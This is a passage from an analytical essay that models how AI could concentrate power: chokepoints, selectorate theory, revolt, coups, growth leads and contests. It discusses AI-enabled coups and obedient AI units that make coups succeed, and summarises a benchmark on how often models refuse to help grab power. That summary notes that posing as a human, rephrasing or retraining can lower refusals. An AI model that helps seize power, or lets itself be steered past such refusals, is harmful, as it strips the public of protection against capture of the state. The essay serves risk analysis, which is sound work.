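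For some inputs, a monopolist's power comes mainly from being able to withhold supply, rather than from raising the price. If an input makes up a fraction *θ* of a product's cost, a 1% rise in its price raises the product's cost by about *θ*%. Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so even a large rise in its price would barely affect what chipmakers' customers pay. But if gallium is unavailable, nobody can make the chips that need it. China put gallium exports under licence in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. These controls are also evidence that it makes sense to count China as one actor for gallium.

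An actor that can stop production may still be unable to produce anything alone. Suppose an AI chip needs ASML's machines, TSMC's packaging and Chinese gallium, with no substitutes. Any of the three suppliers could stop production, but the only minimal decisive coalition for making chips contains all three. Each supplier therefore has a Banzhaf share of 1/3, and the HHI of this power is 0.33. The HHI of each layer is close to 1, which could wrongly suggest that one actor controls the whole chain.

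Measuring each layer separately also hides the fact that some firms operate in several layers. Google designs AI chips, owns more AI computing capacity than anyone else, rents some of it to Anthropic and develops its own models. If four different firms each held one of these positions, the HHI of each layer would be the same, but none of them could use a position in one layer to gain an advantage in the next. An analyst can identify firms that operate in several layers by listing each firm's share in every layer.

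A large seller may depend on its buyers too. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. If one of them switched to chips of its own, Nvidia could lose a substantial part of its income, so its share of chip sales overstates its power to dictate terms to these customers.

How long a monopolist's power lasts depends on how quickly others can replace its supply. Akimitsu cites an assessment that plants already processing bauxite and zinc could yield five times as much gallium as the world now produces, if their owners installed the equipment to recover it. A government worried about gallium should estimate how long installing that equipment would take and how many months of stock its chipmakers hold. If the stock would run out first, China has power over the chipmakers for the months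 in between.

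## Modelling rulers' dependence on other people's cooperation

A chipmaker that will run out of gallium before anyone can replace China's supply depends on China, and sociologists have long treated dependence of this kind as the source of power. Richard Emerson, in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), defined one in terms of the other:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B depends more on A the more B wants something A controls, and less the more easily B can get it elsewhere. In the licensing example, the damage *c* from losing the developer's AI represented the first factor, and the chance *p* of replacing it represented the second.

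Dependence is usually mutual. A ruler needs soldiers to apply force, and soldiers need the ruler's pay. In Emerson's theory, when A has more power than B, B has exactly four ways to narrow the gap. *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, a set of lecture notes, calls these balancing operations. B can want A's goods less, find another source of them, make A want B's goods more, or stop A from getting B's goods elsewhere. Workers who form a union use the last of these. A ruler who fears the generals and buys autonomous weapons is finding another source of force.

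Dean Ball made a similar point about the soldiers, officials and taxpayers a state relies on, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that even universal schooling can be understood as a response to that reliance. But neither this argument nor Emerson's equation includes a budget, so a modeller can't use them to work out how many people a ruler has to satisfy or how much that would cost.

### Whom a ruler has to pay

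Selectorate theory describes a leader's dependence on other people in terms of two groups. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) defines the selectorate, *S*, as the people with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the essential supporters, *W*, as the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Both groups are part of the resident population, *N*. In a simple two-party democracy, *S* is the electorate and *W* is about half of it. In a military junta, *W* may be a dozen officers.

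The leader can spend on public goods, such as roads or a free press, which benefit everyone, or on private goods, such as cash and lucrative contracts, which go only to essential supporters. Zeilberger (2024), in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, restates the budget, which in words is

other income + tax income ≥ *pg* + *Wz*

where *g* is the quantity of public goods, *p* is their price and *z* is the private reward to each essential supporter. The number of supporters affects only the cost of private goods. A leader with few supporters can therefore buy their loyalty one by one, while a leader with millions gets more support for the money by building roads.

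A challenger proposes a rival mix of goods and a coalition of the same size, which must include at least one of the leader's supporters. If any of the leader's supporters prefers the challenger's offer, the leader falls. The challenger can offer the entire budget in the first year, but will choose supporters afresh once in office, so a defector has only a *W*/*S* chance of being among them. The theory assumes that the leader's present supporters keep their places for good. They will therefore accept less from the leader than the challenger offers. If people value goods in proportion to their quantity, the leader survives when

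*g* + *z* + *D*(1 − *W*/*S*)*z* ≥ the challenger's best first-year offer

Here *D* is the weight that supporters give to all future years together, compared with this year.

### A thousand supporters, then ten

Suppose a ruler has a budget of 600 a year, none of it from taxes, and a selectorate of 2,000 people. The ruler needs the support of 1,000 of them, mostly soldiers and officials. One unit of public goods costs 100 and is worth 1 to every resident. A private reward worth 1 to one supporter costs 1. Supporters care as much about the whole future as about this year, so *D* = 1. The numbers in this and the later examples about rulers and coups are invented.

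To make every supporter better off by 1, a leader would have to spend 1,000 on private rewards but only 100 on public goods. The challenger therefore offers six units of public goods, which uses the whole budget. The ruler has to match this offer and so keeps nothing.

AI systems then replace 990 of the supporters. Giving each of the remaining ten 1 more in private rewards now costs only 10, so the challenger offers them 60 each. The ruler can keep their loyalty by paying about 30 each, because a defector would have only a 10 in 2,000 chance of keeping a place. The ruler no longer spends anything on public goods and keeps 299.

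| Essential supporters | Selectorate | Units of public goods | Private reward to each supporter | Ruler keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | 2,000 | 0 | 3.1 | 132 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0 | 30 | 299 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 200 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| None | 2,000 | 0 | – | 600 |

In this model, residents lose their public goods once the ruler needs about 190 supporters or fewer. Cutting the number from ten to one makes almost no difference to the ruler, because a challenger can offer the whole budget to whoever is left. Replacing the last supporter doubles what the ruler keeps. Anyone who waited for a ruler able to govern entirely alone would notice the danger long after most people had lost their public goods.

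The fourth row shows that the ruler benefits from a large selectorate, the pool of possible supporters. If AI also removes most people from that pool, the remaining ten are harder to replace and can demand more for their support.

The example is too abrupt, because the theory normally assumes diminishing returns, so leaders provide some of both goods and shift gradually between them. It also leaves out taxes. A ruler who taxes people's work has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, even with only ten essential supporters, but revenue from automated data centres would weaken that reason. The nearest evidence comes from Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, which found that governments with revenue that required little of their citizens' labour, such as oil income or foreign aid, tended to respond to revolutionary threats by cutting public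 goods, while other governments provided more. Norway, the apparent counterexample, was a democracy before it found oil, so its leaders still needed millions of votes after oil replaced some of its tax revenue.

### Whether an obedient AI system is a supporter

The last row of the table shows a case from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), in which AI that obeys a dictator performs the key functions of the state. In selectorate theory, a supporter matters because they could switch to a challenger. The ruler doesn't need to reward an AI system that cannot switch, so it counts as a power resource, like the ruler's rifles and buildings.

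However, somebody can usually redirect the system, such as the engineer who retrains it, the official who holds the passwords or the developer who sends updates. These people are essential supporters even if they don't think of themselves as political. To estimate *W* after automation, a modeller should therefore count the people who could disable or redirect the AI systems, as well as any staff the ruler still needs.

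AI may break other assumptions of the theory too. The theory treats *W* as a product of a country's institutions, but a ruler who can buy AI systems partly chooses *W*. It also treats members of the selectorate as interchangeable, but no other member can replace the only engineer who understands a system. And it assumes that the challenger needs a coalition of the same size as the ruler's. That is reasonable if the AI systems obey whoever holds office, because a successful challenger inherits them. If they obey the ruler personally, the challenger may need 1,000 people to run a state that the ruler runs with ten.

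The assumption that supporters keep their places was doubtful even before AI. Zeilberger lists rulers who purged their inner circles, including Stalin, Mao and Idi Amin, and works out the case where supporters are as unsure of their future under the ruler as under a challenger. The ruler then has to match the challenger's offer, which in the example means giving the ten supporters 60 each and keeping nothing. Automation could create this uncertainty, since a general who expects a machine to replace him next year has little reason to stay loyal this year. AI might therefore make a ruler less secure while it is replacing supporters, even if it makes the ruler more secure afterwards.

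*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) doubts that the second stage would arrive. It argues that AI systems cannot feel fear, so a regime cannot threaten them into compliance, and that "machine loyalty" would not be loyalty. Meanwhile, the regime would have more redundant and disaffected citizens. The point about fear seems weak on its own, because a machine can be reliable without feeling fear. It matters if AI systems develop aims that their developers did not intend. A modeller would then have to treat them as actors again, specifically as supporters who might defect and whom the ruler does not know how to reward.

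### Evidence for selectorate theory

Nobody can count essential supporters directly, so the theory's index of *W* is based on features of the regime, such as whether it is military and how openly and competitively it selects its chief executive. Democracies score highly on nearly all of these features, so a correlation between the index and public goods might only mean that democracies provide more public goods for other reasons, such as a free press.

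The original tests dealt with this by removing from a measure of democracy everything that *W* could predict, then controlling for what was left. This attributed any effect the two shared to *W*. Critics objected in 2008 that much of the evidence for *W* disappeared with ordinary controls for democracy. The theory's originators accepted the criticism of their method and ran new tests that did not use it. They reported that *W* had a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits.

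The reply restores much of the evidence, although the new tests still rely on an index that overlaps with democracy. *Political Life Cycles*, by Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, tests a different prediction by following leaders through their time in office. The longer leaders stay, the fewer public goods and freedoms they provide, and the larger the share of rewards that is private. Differences between democracies and autocracies cannot easily explain a change during one leader's tenure. But two of the three authors helped create the theory, and a longer tenure is not the same as a smaller *W*.

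None of these tests includes a state where machines did the work of most soldiers and officials. In the data, regimes with a small *W* still depended on thousands of people to carry out orders, even if few of them could remove the leader. The theory is therefore more reliable for predicting the direction of change under AI than the size of that change.

### Legal power, de facto power and revolt

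People outside the selectorate can still influence a ruler by threatening to revolt. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson distinguish legal power, which institutions assign (such as a vote or a veto), from de facto power, which a group has because it can fight, strike, riot or pay others to do so. Workers in nineteenth-century Europe often had little legal power, but governments had reason to fear their de facto power.

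*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) restates Acemoglu and Robinson's account as a game. An elite decides how much to redistribute, and the rest of the population accepts or revolts. The elite concedes just enough to make revolt not worthwhile. In a simple version, where a revolt succeeds with probability *q*, wins a prize *V* and costs the rebels *c*,

concession = *qV* − *c*, or 0 if this is negative

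If *q* = 0.5, *V* = 100 a year and *c* = 20 a year, the elite concedes 30 a year. Nobody revolts, but the threat of revolt determines the policy, as in Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions.

But the threat may not last. Suppose people can organise a revolt in only one year out of ten. The elite has no reason to pay them in the other nine. Even if it hands over the whole 100 whenever the threat returns, people receive an average of 10 a year, which is less than the 30 a revolt is worth to them. People won't believe promises of more, because the elite would break them once the threat passed. The elite can prevent a revolt by giving people a vote that lasts through the years when they can't organise. If people could organise every other year, temporary payments could average up to 50 a year, which would be enough to prevent a revolt without extending the vote.

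Some historical evidence supports this account. *Crisis without Collapse* cites research by Aidt and Jensen, who found that extensions of the vote in Europe between 1820 and 1938 correlated with signs of a revolutionary threat. It also gives the example of Bismarck, who introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the socialist party whose supporters he was trying to win over.

AI could change several terms at once. If automated forces reduce *q* from 0.5 to 0.1, *qV* − *c* falls from 30 to −10, and the elite need not concede anything. People whose labour nobody needs also lose the threat of a strike, which can hurt an elite even when the strikers could never win a fight. But AI might also make the economy much richer. With *q* = 0.1 and *V* = 1,000, the concession would rise from 30 to 80, but fall from 30% of the prize to 8%. People end up poorer if their chance of winning falls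 faster than the prize grows.

The vote might also become less secure. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, people won the vote to protect themselves in years when they could not threaten the elite, but they could usually expect to be able to threaten it again. AI might end that expectation. Legal power would then need other support, such as AI police that enforced court orders against the officials who deployed them. People who still have leverage would do better to demand such safeguards than another temporary payment.

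Some people would keep their leverage over AI for longer than others. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models a small elite that controls what AI depends on, such as computing capacity and its supply chain. This elite stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent, even if the AI is not aligned with human interests at all. To be better off too, the rest of the population needs highly aligned AI much earlier, if it also has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. This is worrying if the same elite decides how much to spend on alignment, because it would have the least reason to hurry.

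### Coups as coordination problems

In selectorate theory, a supporter compares two offers. An officer deciding whether to join a coup also has to guess what the other officers will do.

Suppose a seizure of power needs ten commanders, and each obeys with probability 0.8. If they decide independently, all ten obey with probability 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11. If AI systems that always obey replace eight of them, the probability rises to 0.8² = 0.64. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes an extreme case in which one person directs millions of superintelligent AI systems and develops weapons without human workers who might raise the alarm.

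Independence is a poor assumption, though. The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coups worldwide between 1950 and 2000, and interviewed people involved in several coup attempts in Ghana. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, he concluded that coups are coordination games, in which each officer wants to do what the others are doing, rather than battles won by the stronger side or elections won by the more popular side. Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable, for example by seizing the main radio station. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Sutton's (2016) review of his book *Seizing Power*.

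If commanders follow the same signals, they tend to obey or refuse together. Suppose the coup looks likely to succeed 75% of the time, and each commander then obeys with probability 0.98. The rest of the time, each obeys with probability 0.26. Each commander's overall chance of obeying is still 0.8, but all of them are much more likely to obey than if they decided independently.

| How commanders decide | Ten human commanders | Two human commanders and eight obedient AI systems |
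|---|---|---|
| Independently | 11% | 64% |
| Mostly in response to the same signal | 61% | 74% |
| Always alike | 80% | 80% |

Assuming that commanders decide independently exaggerates both the safety that ten human commanders provide and the danger of replacing eight of them. If commanders always act alike, replacing eight makes no difference, because the remaining two would refuse in exactly the cases where all ten would have.

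But these calculations keep each commander's chance of obeying at 0.8, even though it might rise once the other eight are certain to obey. A model of coordination has to derive that chance instead of assuming it. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) does this with a standard tool from game theory. A coup succeeds if at least a share *θ* of potential participants join. Each participant gains *b* if it succeeds and loses *k* if it fails, and those who stay out get nothing. Each person sees only a slightly inaccurate signal of *θ*.

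Consider someone whose signal leaves them exactly undecided. When signals are almost accurate, this person has no idea what share of the others received more encouraging signals, so every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance that at least *θ* join is then 1 − *θ*. Joining breaks even when (1 − *θ*)*b* = *θk*, or

*θ* = *b* / (*b* + *k*)

Below this threshold everyone joins, and above it nobody does.

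Baker and colleagues do not model AI, but their model is easy to extend to it. Suppose *b* = *k*, so the threshold is 0.5. No unit will join a coup that needs 70% of the army. Now suppose the plotters control AI units that make up half the army. They need another 20% of the army, which is 40% of the human units. That is below the threshold, so all the human units join, though none would have joined without the AI units.

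The same AI units would protect the government if they were loyal to it. Before automation, everyone would have joined a coup that needed 40% of the army. With half the army automated and loyal, the plotters would need 80% of the human units, and nobody would join. Whether automation makes a coup more likely therefore depends on who commands the AI units, not just on how many soldiers have been automated.

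In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) analyse the old fear that an army strong enough to protect a state is also strong enough to overthrow it. They argue that disloyal soldiers would have to defeat the state's enemies after taking power, so a serious foreign threat encourages loyalty. The commander of an automated army would face the same enemies, but would not have to worry that a coup would split the army before it fought them, so the threat might do less to deter a coup.

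Baker and colleagues fitted their model to 10,764 observations, each covering one country in one year between 1950 and 2021. Coups were attempted in 839 of them and succeeded in 376 (45%). Of the 82 attempts they classed as strong because they had broad popular support, 71 succeeded, compared with none of the 198 they classed as weak because they were conspiracies. The authorities may have uncovered many of the conspiracies before they began, in which case those attempts were classed as weak partly because they had failed, and the difference is weaker evidence that participation matters than it appears.

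In Singh's data, coups by higher-ranking officers were more likely to succeed, which he attributed to the officers' credibility. Sutton points out that senior officers may simply command more force. Sutton adds that Singh's theory assumes officers care more about avoiding bloodshed within the army than about which side wins. Baker and colleagues cite laboratory experiments that gave only limited support to predictions from this kind of coordination model.

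In their results, regimes that did more to protect themselves against coups appeared weaker, probably because the regimes in most danger took the most precautions. Later studies of AI and coups could face the same problem. If rulers who fear coups are the first to automate their armies, a simple comparison might suggest that automation makes rulers less secure even if it makes them more secure.

### How readily AI models help people take power

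The commanders example also assumes that the AI systems always obey. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about this assumption in *PowerBench*, which measures how often AI models refuse to help users shift power. They tested 24 language models, 12 from American developers and 12 from Chinese ones, on 576 requests that would shift power and 192 control requests that would not. Each request was a single message set in a context such as work, government or diplomacy. None of the power-shifting requests specified a method, so a model could not refuse because of the method.

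| Request | What the user asks for | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | To gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| Disempowerment | To make somebody else lose power, without gaining any | 14.5% |
| Power grabbing | To gain power by taking it from somebody else | 23.6% |
| Control | Something models tend to refuse, but which shifts no power | 20.3% |

Every model refused power grabbing more often than disempowerment, and disempowerment more often than self-empowerment. On average, the models refused 13.8% of power-grabbing requests when the user wanted to take power from an individual and 41.3% when the user wanted to take it from a society. Individual models refused between 1.0% and 35.1% of all power-shifting requests.

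Martorell and colleagues also tested versions of the requests with different nationalities, in eight languages, and from users who said they were AI agents, collecting 495,936 responses. The odds of a model refusing a power-shifting request roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent. That may be reassuring, but it also gives AI agents a reason to pose as humans. Nationality made a smaller difference. Models were somewhat more willing to help take power from the American side than from the Chinese side, regardless of their developer's country.

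If the eight AI systems in the commanders example were copies of one model and all refused together 41.3% of the time, the seizure would succeed with probability 0.587 × 0.64 ≈ 0.38. If each refused independently at the same rate, the probability would be below 0.01. Copies of a single model would therefore be a much weaker safeguard than eight systems that made separate judgements.

However, the benchmark figure does not estimate how often a military AI system would refuse an illegal order. Models might refuse explicit requests for help with a coup far more often, because the benchmark's requests involved no harmful or illegal means. They might also refuse less often, because a plotter could rephrase the request, ask repeatedly or retrain the model. In a preliminary test of eight models, refusals fell when the models could reason before answering, which the main experiment did not allow.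 An automated judge graded every response and agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88% of a sample of 60.

The average refusal rate across AI models may matter less than the lowest, since a plotter needs only one capable model that will help. Still, Martorell and colleagues plan to release the benchmark, so researchers could run it on each new model. If AI models steadily became less likely to refuse to help with society-wide power grabs, that would be a reason to raise the probability of obedience in a model of coups, even if nobody knew its exact value.

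### Recent models of AI and authoritarian rule

Other formal work from 2025 and 2026 examines how rulers could use AI to watch, persuade or administer people. *AI-tocracy dynamics* (Gomes, 2026) models a government that invests in digital surveillance to keep control. In the simulations, a deeply autocratic regime can coexist with rapid progress in AI if its surveillance is effective. If it is ineffective, deeper authoritarianism comes with a decline in AI technology, output and welfare.

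*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* argues that frightened people give evasive and censored signals, so AI systems trained on their behaviour learn from distorted data. A model could include this effect by making surveillance less accurate as repression increases. This might limit how far Gomes's prosperous autocracies could go, although the distortion would affect a system that monitors purchases and movements less than one that tries to detect political opinions.

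A ruler who needs a majority might also try to change what the majority wants. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites who must win majority approval under uncertainty, when AI makes persuasion cheaper. A single elite polarises society faster as the cost falls. With two competing elites the result is less certain, because each may also want to build cohesion around its own position to shut out the other. Selectorate theory cannot represent this, since it treats supporters' preferences as given. The number of essential supporters could stay at half the electorate while the ruler came to depend on them less by shaping their preferences, a kind of power Lukes thought the older definitions missed.

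In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) considers how a democratic government could unintentionally reduce a future autocrat's dependence on officials. An executive who wants to turn a regulator against political opponents normally has to persuade many officials to interpret the rules selectively, and some may refuse or leak. If the regulator has automated its reviews, the executive inherits a more obedient system that can process thousands of cases and produce a plausible justification for each.

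In Peterson's model, a government first sets safeguards, then adopts AI under pressure to modernise. A successor, who is autocratic with probability *δ*, then takes over. Actions are clearly legal, clearly illegal or open to dispute. The AI review process passes or flags each action, and Peterson calls the boundary between passed and flagged actions the alignment surface. A clear and stable boundary makes open violations easier to detect, but an autocratic successor can also study the boundary and revise disputed actions until they pass.

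The model therefore implies that better auditing can eventually increase the risk. Once safeguards deter open violations, further standardising the rules mainly helps insiders find what they can get away with. The model also implies that a temporary push to automate can leave a lasting vulnerability, because later governments may find the new procedures hard to reverse. Peterson suggests judging safeguards partly by how much a hostile successor would learn from them, but does not conclude that governments should reject standard rules or audits.

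Human officials would still provide a check only if they used their discretion. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems used by authorities in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. The study is qualitative and covers only systems with enough public documentation to examine, so it cannot show how common any problem is. It found features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies. One was that overseers failed to follow the oversight procedures. A ruler does not have to persuade an official who approves everything a system recommends, so that official should not count towards *W*.

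## Modelling leads that grow and power that cannot be reversed

A ruler who no longer needs soldiers or officials can still lose to a rival with better AI. To judge whether one actor could get far enough ahead to be safe from every rival, a modeller needs to explain how leads change over time. Models of relative growth, contests and markets with high fixed costs each explain part of this. Even a decisive lead may not last, so the modeller also has to estimate how likely the resulting concentration of power is to end.

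### An economy that outgrows the rest

Suppose one country produces a quarter of the world's output. It grows by 30% a year because of AI, while everyone else grows by 3%. (The numbers in this and the later examples are invented unless they come from a named source.) After *t* years, its output divided by everyone else's is

(0.25 / 0.75) × (1.30 / 1.03)^*t*

The ratio starts at 1/3 and rises by about 26% a year. It passes 1 in just under five years and reaches 9, which corresponds to 90% of world output, in about 14.

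| Leader's growth rate | Years to 50% of world output | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 50 |
| 15% | 10 | 30 |
| 30% | 5 | 14 |
| 100% | 2 | 5 |

OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* collects predictions across this range. Amodei has suggested economic growth of 10–15% a year, the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner 30% or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas a doubling every year. Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* were more cautious. They thought exceptionally rapid AI progress could greatly increase growth, but gave such progress a 14% chance.

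The growth rate affects only when the leader reaches 90%, since any gap in growth that lasts long enough will take it there. But the gap may not last, and there are historical examples both ways. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, output per person in Britain was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) asks whether AI could separate countries as the Industrial Revolution did. However, the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the richest countries have grown more slowly than many developing ones over the last 25 years.

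### Growth that rises with size

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives a reason why the gap might last and even widen. At present, output depends on a labour force that nobody can expand quickly. If AI and robots could do all mental and physical work, a country could turn output into more labour, which would produce more output. Its growth rate would then rise as its economy grew. The essay illustrates this with the formula

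*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is starting output and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *kY*, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. With *k* = 0.001, an economy of 60 starts growing at 6% a year and one of 40 at 4%. After ten years they have reached 150 and 67, and after 16 years 1,500 and 111. The larger economy's share of the total has risen from 60% to 93%, although both followed the same rule. Just before year 17, the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, so it has to fail at some point before then. Forethought thinks that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with the vast majority, and that the technological limit may be a doubling in mere weeks.

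Trade weakens the argument because countries that trade extensively grow as one economy. A country with 25% of world output that tried to grow alone would face a bloc with 75%, which would grow three times as fast. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. Forethought finds it plausible that the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and the essay estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The eightfold rise must apply to the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, since eight times 25% is 200%. That ratio would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73% of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

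No country makes everything it needs. Chips are the clearest example because they depend on single suppliers in several countries. Forethought imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third, leaving the leader's share unchanged. But the losses might not be equal. If the leader's output falls from 60 to 20 while the others' combined output falls from 40 to 20, the leader is no longer ahead. A gradual separation, which Forethought considers more likely, would be safer for the leader.

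Some steps in production may also be hard to speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science much more than drug development, where researchers have to wait for experiments. If AI made nine tenths of the work 100 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would be only about nine times faster. Such a bottleneck slows the leader's growth, but it helps rivals only if they are not held up at the same step.

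### How fast others copy

Forethought is most convinced by the objection that countries behind the frontier can copy what the leader had to discover. Japan and China grew this way in the twentieth century. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving American training techniques, and OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of its performance.

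Copying changes where the growth model ends up. Suppose that each year the others recover a fraction *φ* of the ground they have lost since the start, measured in logarithms. The leader's advantage stops growing when its yearly gain equals what the others recover:

total gain = exp[ln(1.30 / 1.03) / *φ*]

To go from a quarter of world output to 90%, the leader has to increase the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's by a factor of 27. It never reaches 90% if *φ* is above about 7% a year. Its share levels off at 77% if *φ* is 10%, and at 46% if *φ* is 25%, in which case it never overtakes the rest of the world combined.

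How far a leader can pull ahead depends partly on whether copying speeds up when the leader does. A commenter on a forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that leaks and spying happen at human speed, and would not become 100 times faster because a country progressed 100 times faster. In the model above, a leader that doubled its output every year could reach 90% unless *φ* were above 20%. Cotra's point that a constant lead in time becomes a growing lead in capability also applies to income. In the central scenario of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, late adoption leaves average incomes in developing countries at about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay. But followers might use AI to copy, which would shorten the delay.

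The leader could try to prevent copying by banning exports of AI services and machines, but its own companies would lose sales. Forethought expects competing American firms to sell AI advice to places such as Germany, where existing workers and factories would use it to build robots. It therefore expects much of the new technology to originate outside the United States. A group that had seized power in a coup and automated the government might find it easier to block such sales. A bloc of allies might also block them for security reasons, and export controls on AI chips are a step in that direction.

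Allies might also hesitate because they could be shut out next. If 51 of 100 equal economies shut out the other 49 and outgrow them, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this may prefer that nobody starts shutting others out. Forethought thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

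A temporary lead could also become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If each country claimed space in proportion to its output, a leader with 90% of output would get only 90% of space, but the others could no longer catch up by copying its technology.

Forethought considers it unlikely, though plausible, that a single company could outgrow the world. In its example, a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of factories and robots and has nine months to overtake the world's $400 trillion of productive capital. If its capital doubles every month, it ends with $512 trillion. If doubling takes a year, as the essay first estimated for the period soon after AI can do all human work, the company needs its monopoly for almost nine years, even if nobody else's capital grows.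 Forethought added in a later note that faster doubling now looks more plausible. The calculation assumes that the government does not step in.

### What a lead is worth in a contest

A richer side can still lose a war, a lawsuit or a race to control a market. Economists represent such struggles with a contest success function, which converts each side's resources into its chance of winning. In the version associated with the economist Gordon Tullock, if the sides have resources *x* and *y*,

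chance that the first side wins = *x*^*m* / (*x*^*m* + *y*^*m*)

The exponent *m* measures how decisive resources are. At *m* = 0, each side has an even chance of winning whatever its resources, and as *m* grows, the side with more resources becomes almost certain to win. If resources are split 60–40, the stronger side wins 60% of the time at *m* = 1 and about 88% of the time at *m* = 5, since 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 and 7.6/8.6 ≈ 0.88.

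The difference grows if each contest affects the next. Suppose the loser gives the winner 10 units of resources each time, until one side has all 100.

| *m* | Stronger side wins the first contest | Stronger side ends up with everything | Average number of contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 24 |
| 1 | 60% | 75% | 8 |
| 2 | 69% | 83% | 6 |
| 5 | 88% | 94% | 4 |

One side ends up with everything whatever the value of *m*, even when resources have no effect on who wins. A higher *m* makes this happen sooner and makes an upset less likely. The weaker side has about four contests in which to change the rules when *m* = 5, and about 24 when *m* = 0. The result depends on the loser being unable to rebuild between contests.

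Nobody knows the value of *m* for AI. A researcher could in principle estimate it from many contests by comparing the odds of winning with the ratio of resources. But eight wins in ten contests by a side with a 60–40 lead would hardly settle the value, because that side would win at least eight about 17% of the time if *m* were 1. There have been fewer than ten contests for control of a government between a developer with advanced AI and the state. In military disputes, the capability ratio predicts outcomes barely better than guessing. Perhaps *m* is low in such disputes, or the ratio is a bad measure of strength.

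There may also be no single value of *m*. A slightly better AI system might win nearly every cyber attack on a weaker one but make little difference to a long war. *m* also depends on the unit of measurement. If an AI system's capability rises with the square root of the computing capacity behind it, then *m* = 5 for capability is equivalent to *m* = 2.5 for computing capacity, and the side with a 60–40 lead in chips wins 73% of the time.

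Even the form of the function is uncertain. Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, uses one in which the difference between the two sides matters instead of the ratio:

chance that the first side wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−*λ*(*x* − *y*)))

Here *λ* has the same role as *m*. With *λ* = 0.1, a 60–40 lead again wins 88% of the time, but a lead of 6 to 4 wins only 55% of the time and a lead of 600 to 400 is almost certain to win. The first formula with *m* = 5 gives 88% in all three cases. If AI made both sides ten times as strong, starting from a 60–40 lead, the weaker side's chance of winning would stay at 12% under the first formula but fall almost to zero under the second.

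### Scale economies and how long leads last

Developers must pay for their resources through sales, so the number of serious contestants depends partly on the market. Training a foundation model, a large model adaptable to many uses, is expensive, but serving another customer costs little. The same model can plan a holiday or check code for errors, so its owner can spread the cost of training over several industries. For these reasons, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) predicts that only a few firms will make the most advanced models. Akimitsu reports that Korinek and Vipra (2025) similarly find that economies of scale and scope in computing, data and talent push the market towards concentration.

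A textbook model shows when high costs have this effect. Suppose *n* firms sell the same product and each decides how much to supply. With a simple demand curve, each firm earns

*M* / (*n* + 1)² − *F*

where *M* is a measure of the size of the market and *F* is the fixed cost of training. If *M* = 100 and *F* = 4, four firms can just break even. If *F* rises to 16, a single firm makes money but two would each lose it. However, if *M* also quadruples, there is room for four firms again. Higher training costs therefore reduce the number of developers only if they rise faster than the market does.

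The model predicts how many firms survive but not which, and the surviving firms may change rank. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives trend estimates that help show how far behind a follower might be. The computation used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year, and the amount needed to reach a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year. Together, these trends amount to a more than tenfold improvement each year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing capacity but equally good algorithms would therefore be less than a year behind. If the leader kept its best algorithms secret, the follower would be further behind.

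Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity suggest that AI companies' ranking can change quickly. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity grew as fast as their spending on computing, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI about 16 months after December 2025. But the five largest American owners' combined share of the world's AI computing capacity has been rising. A company can therefore lose its lead quickly even while the largest owners, as a group, pull further ahead of everyone else.

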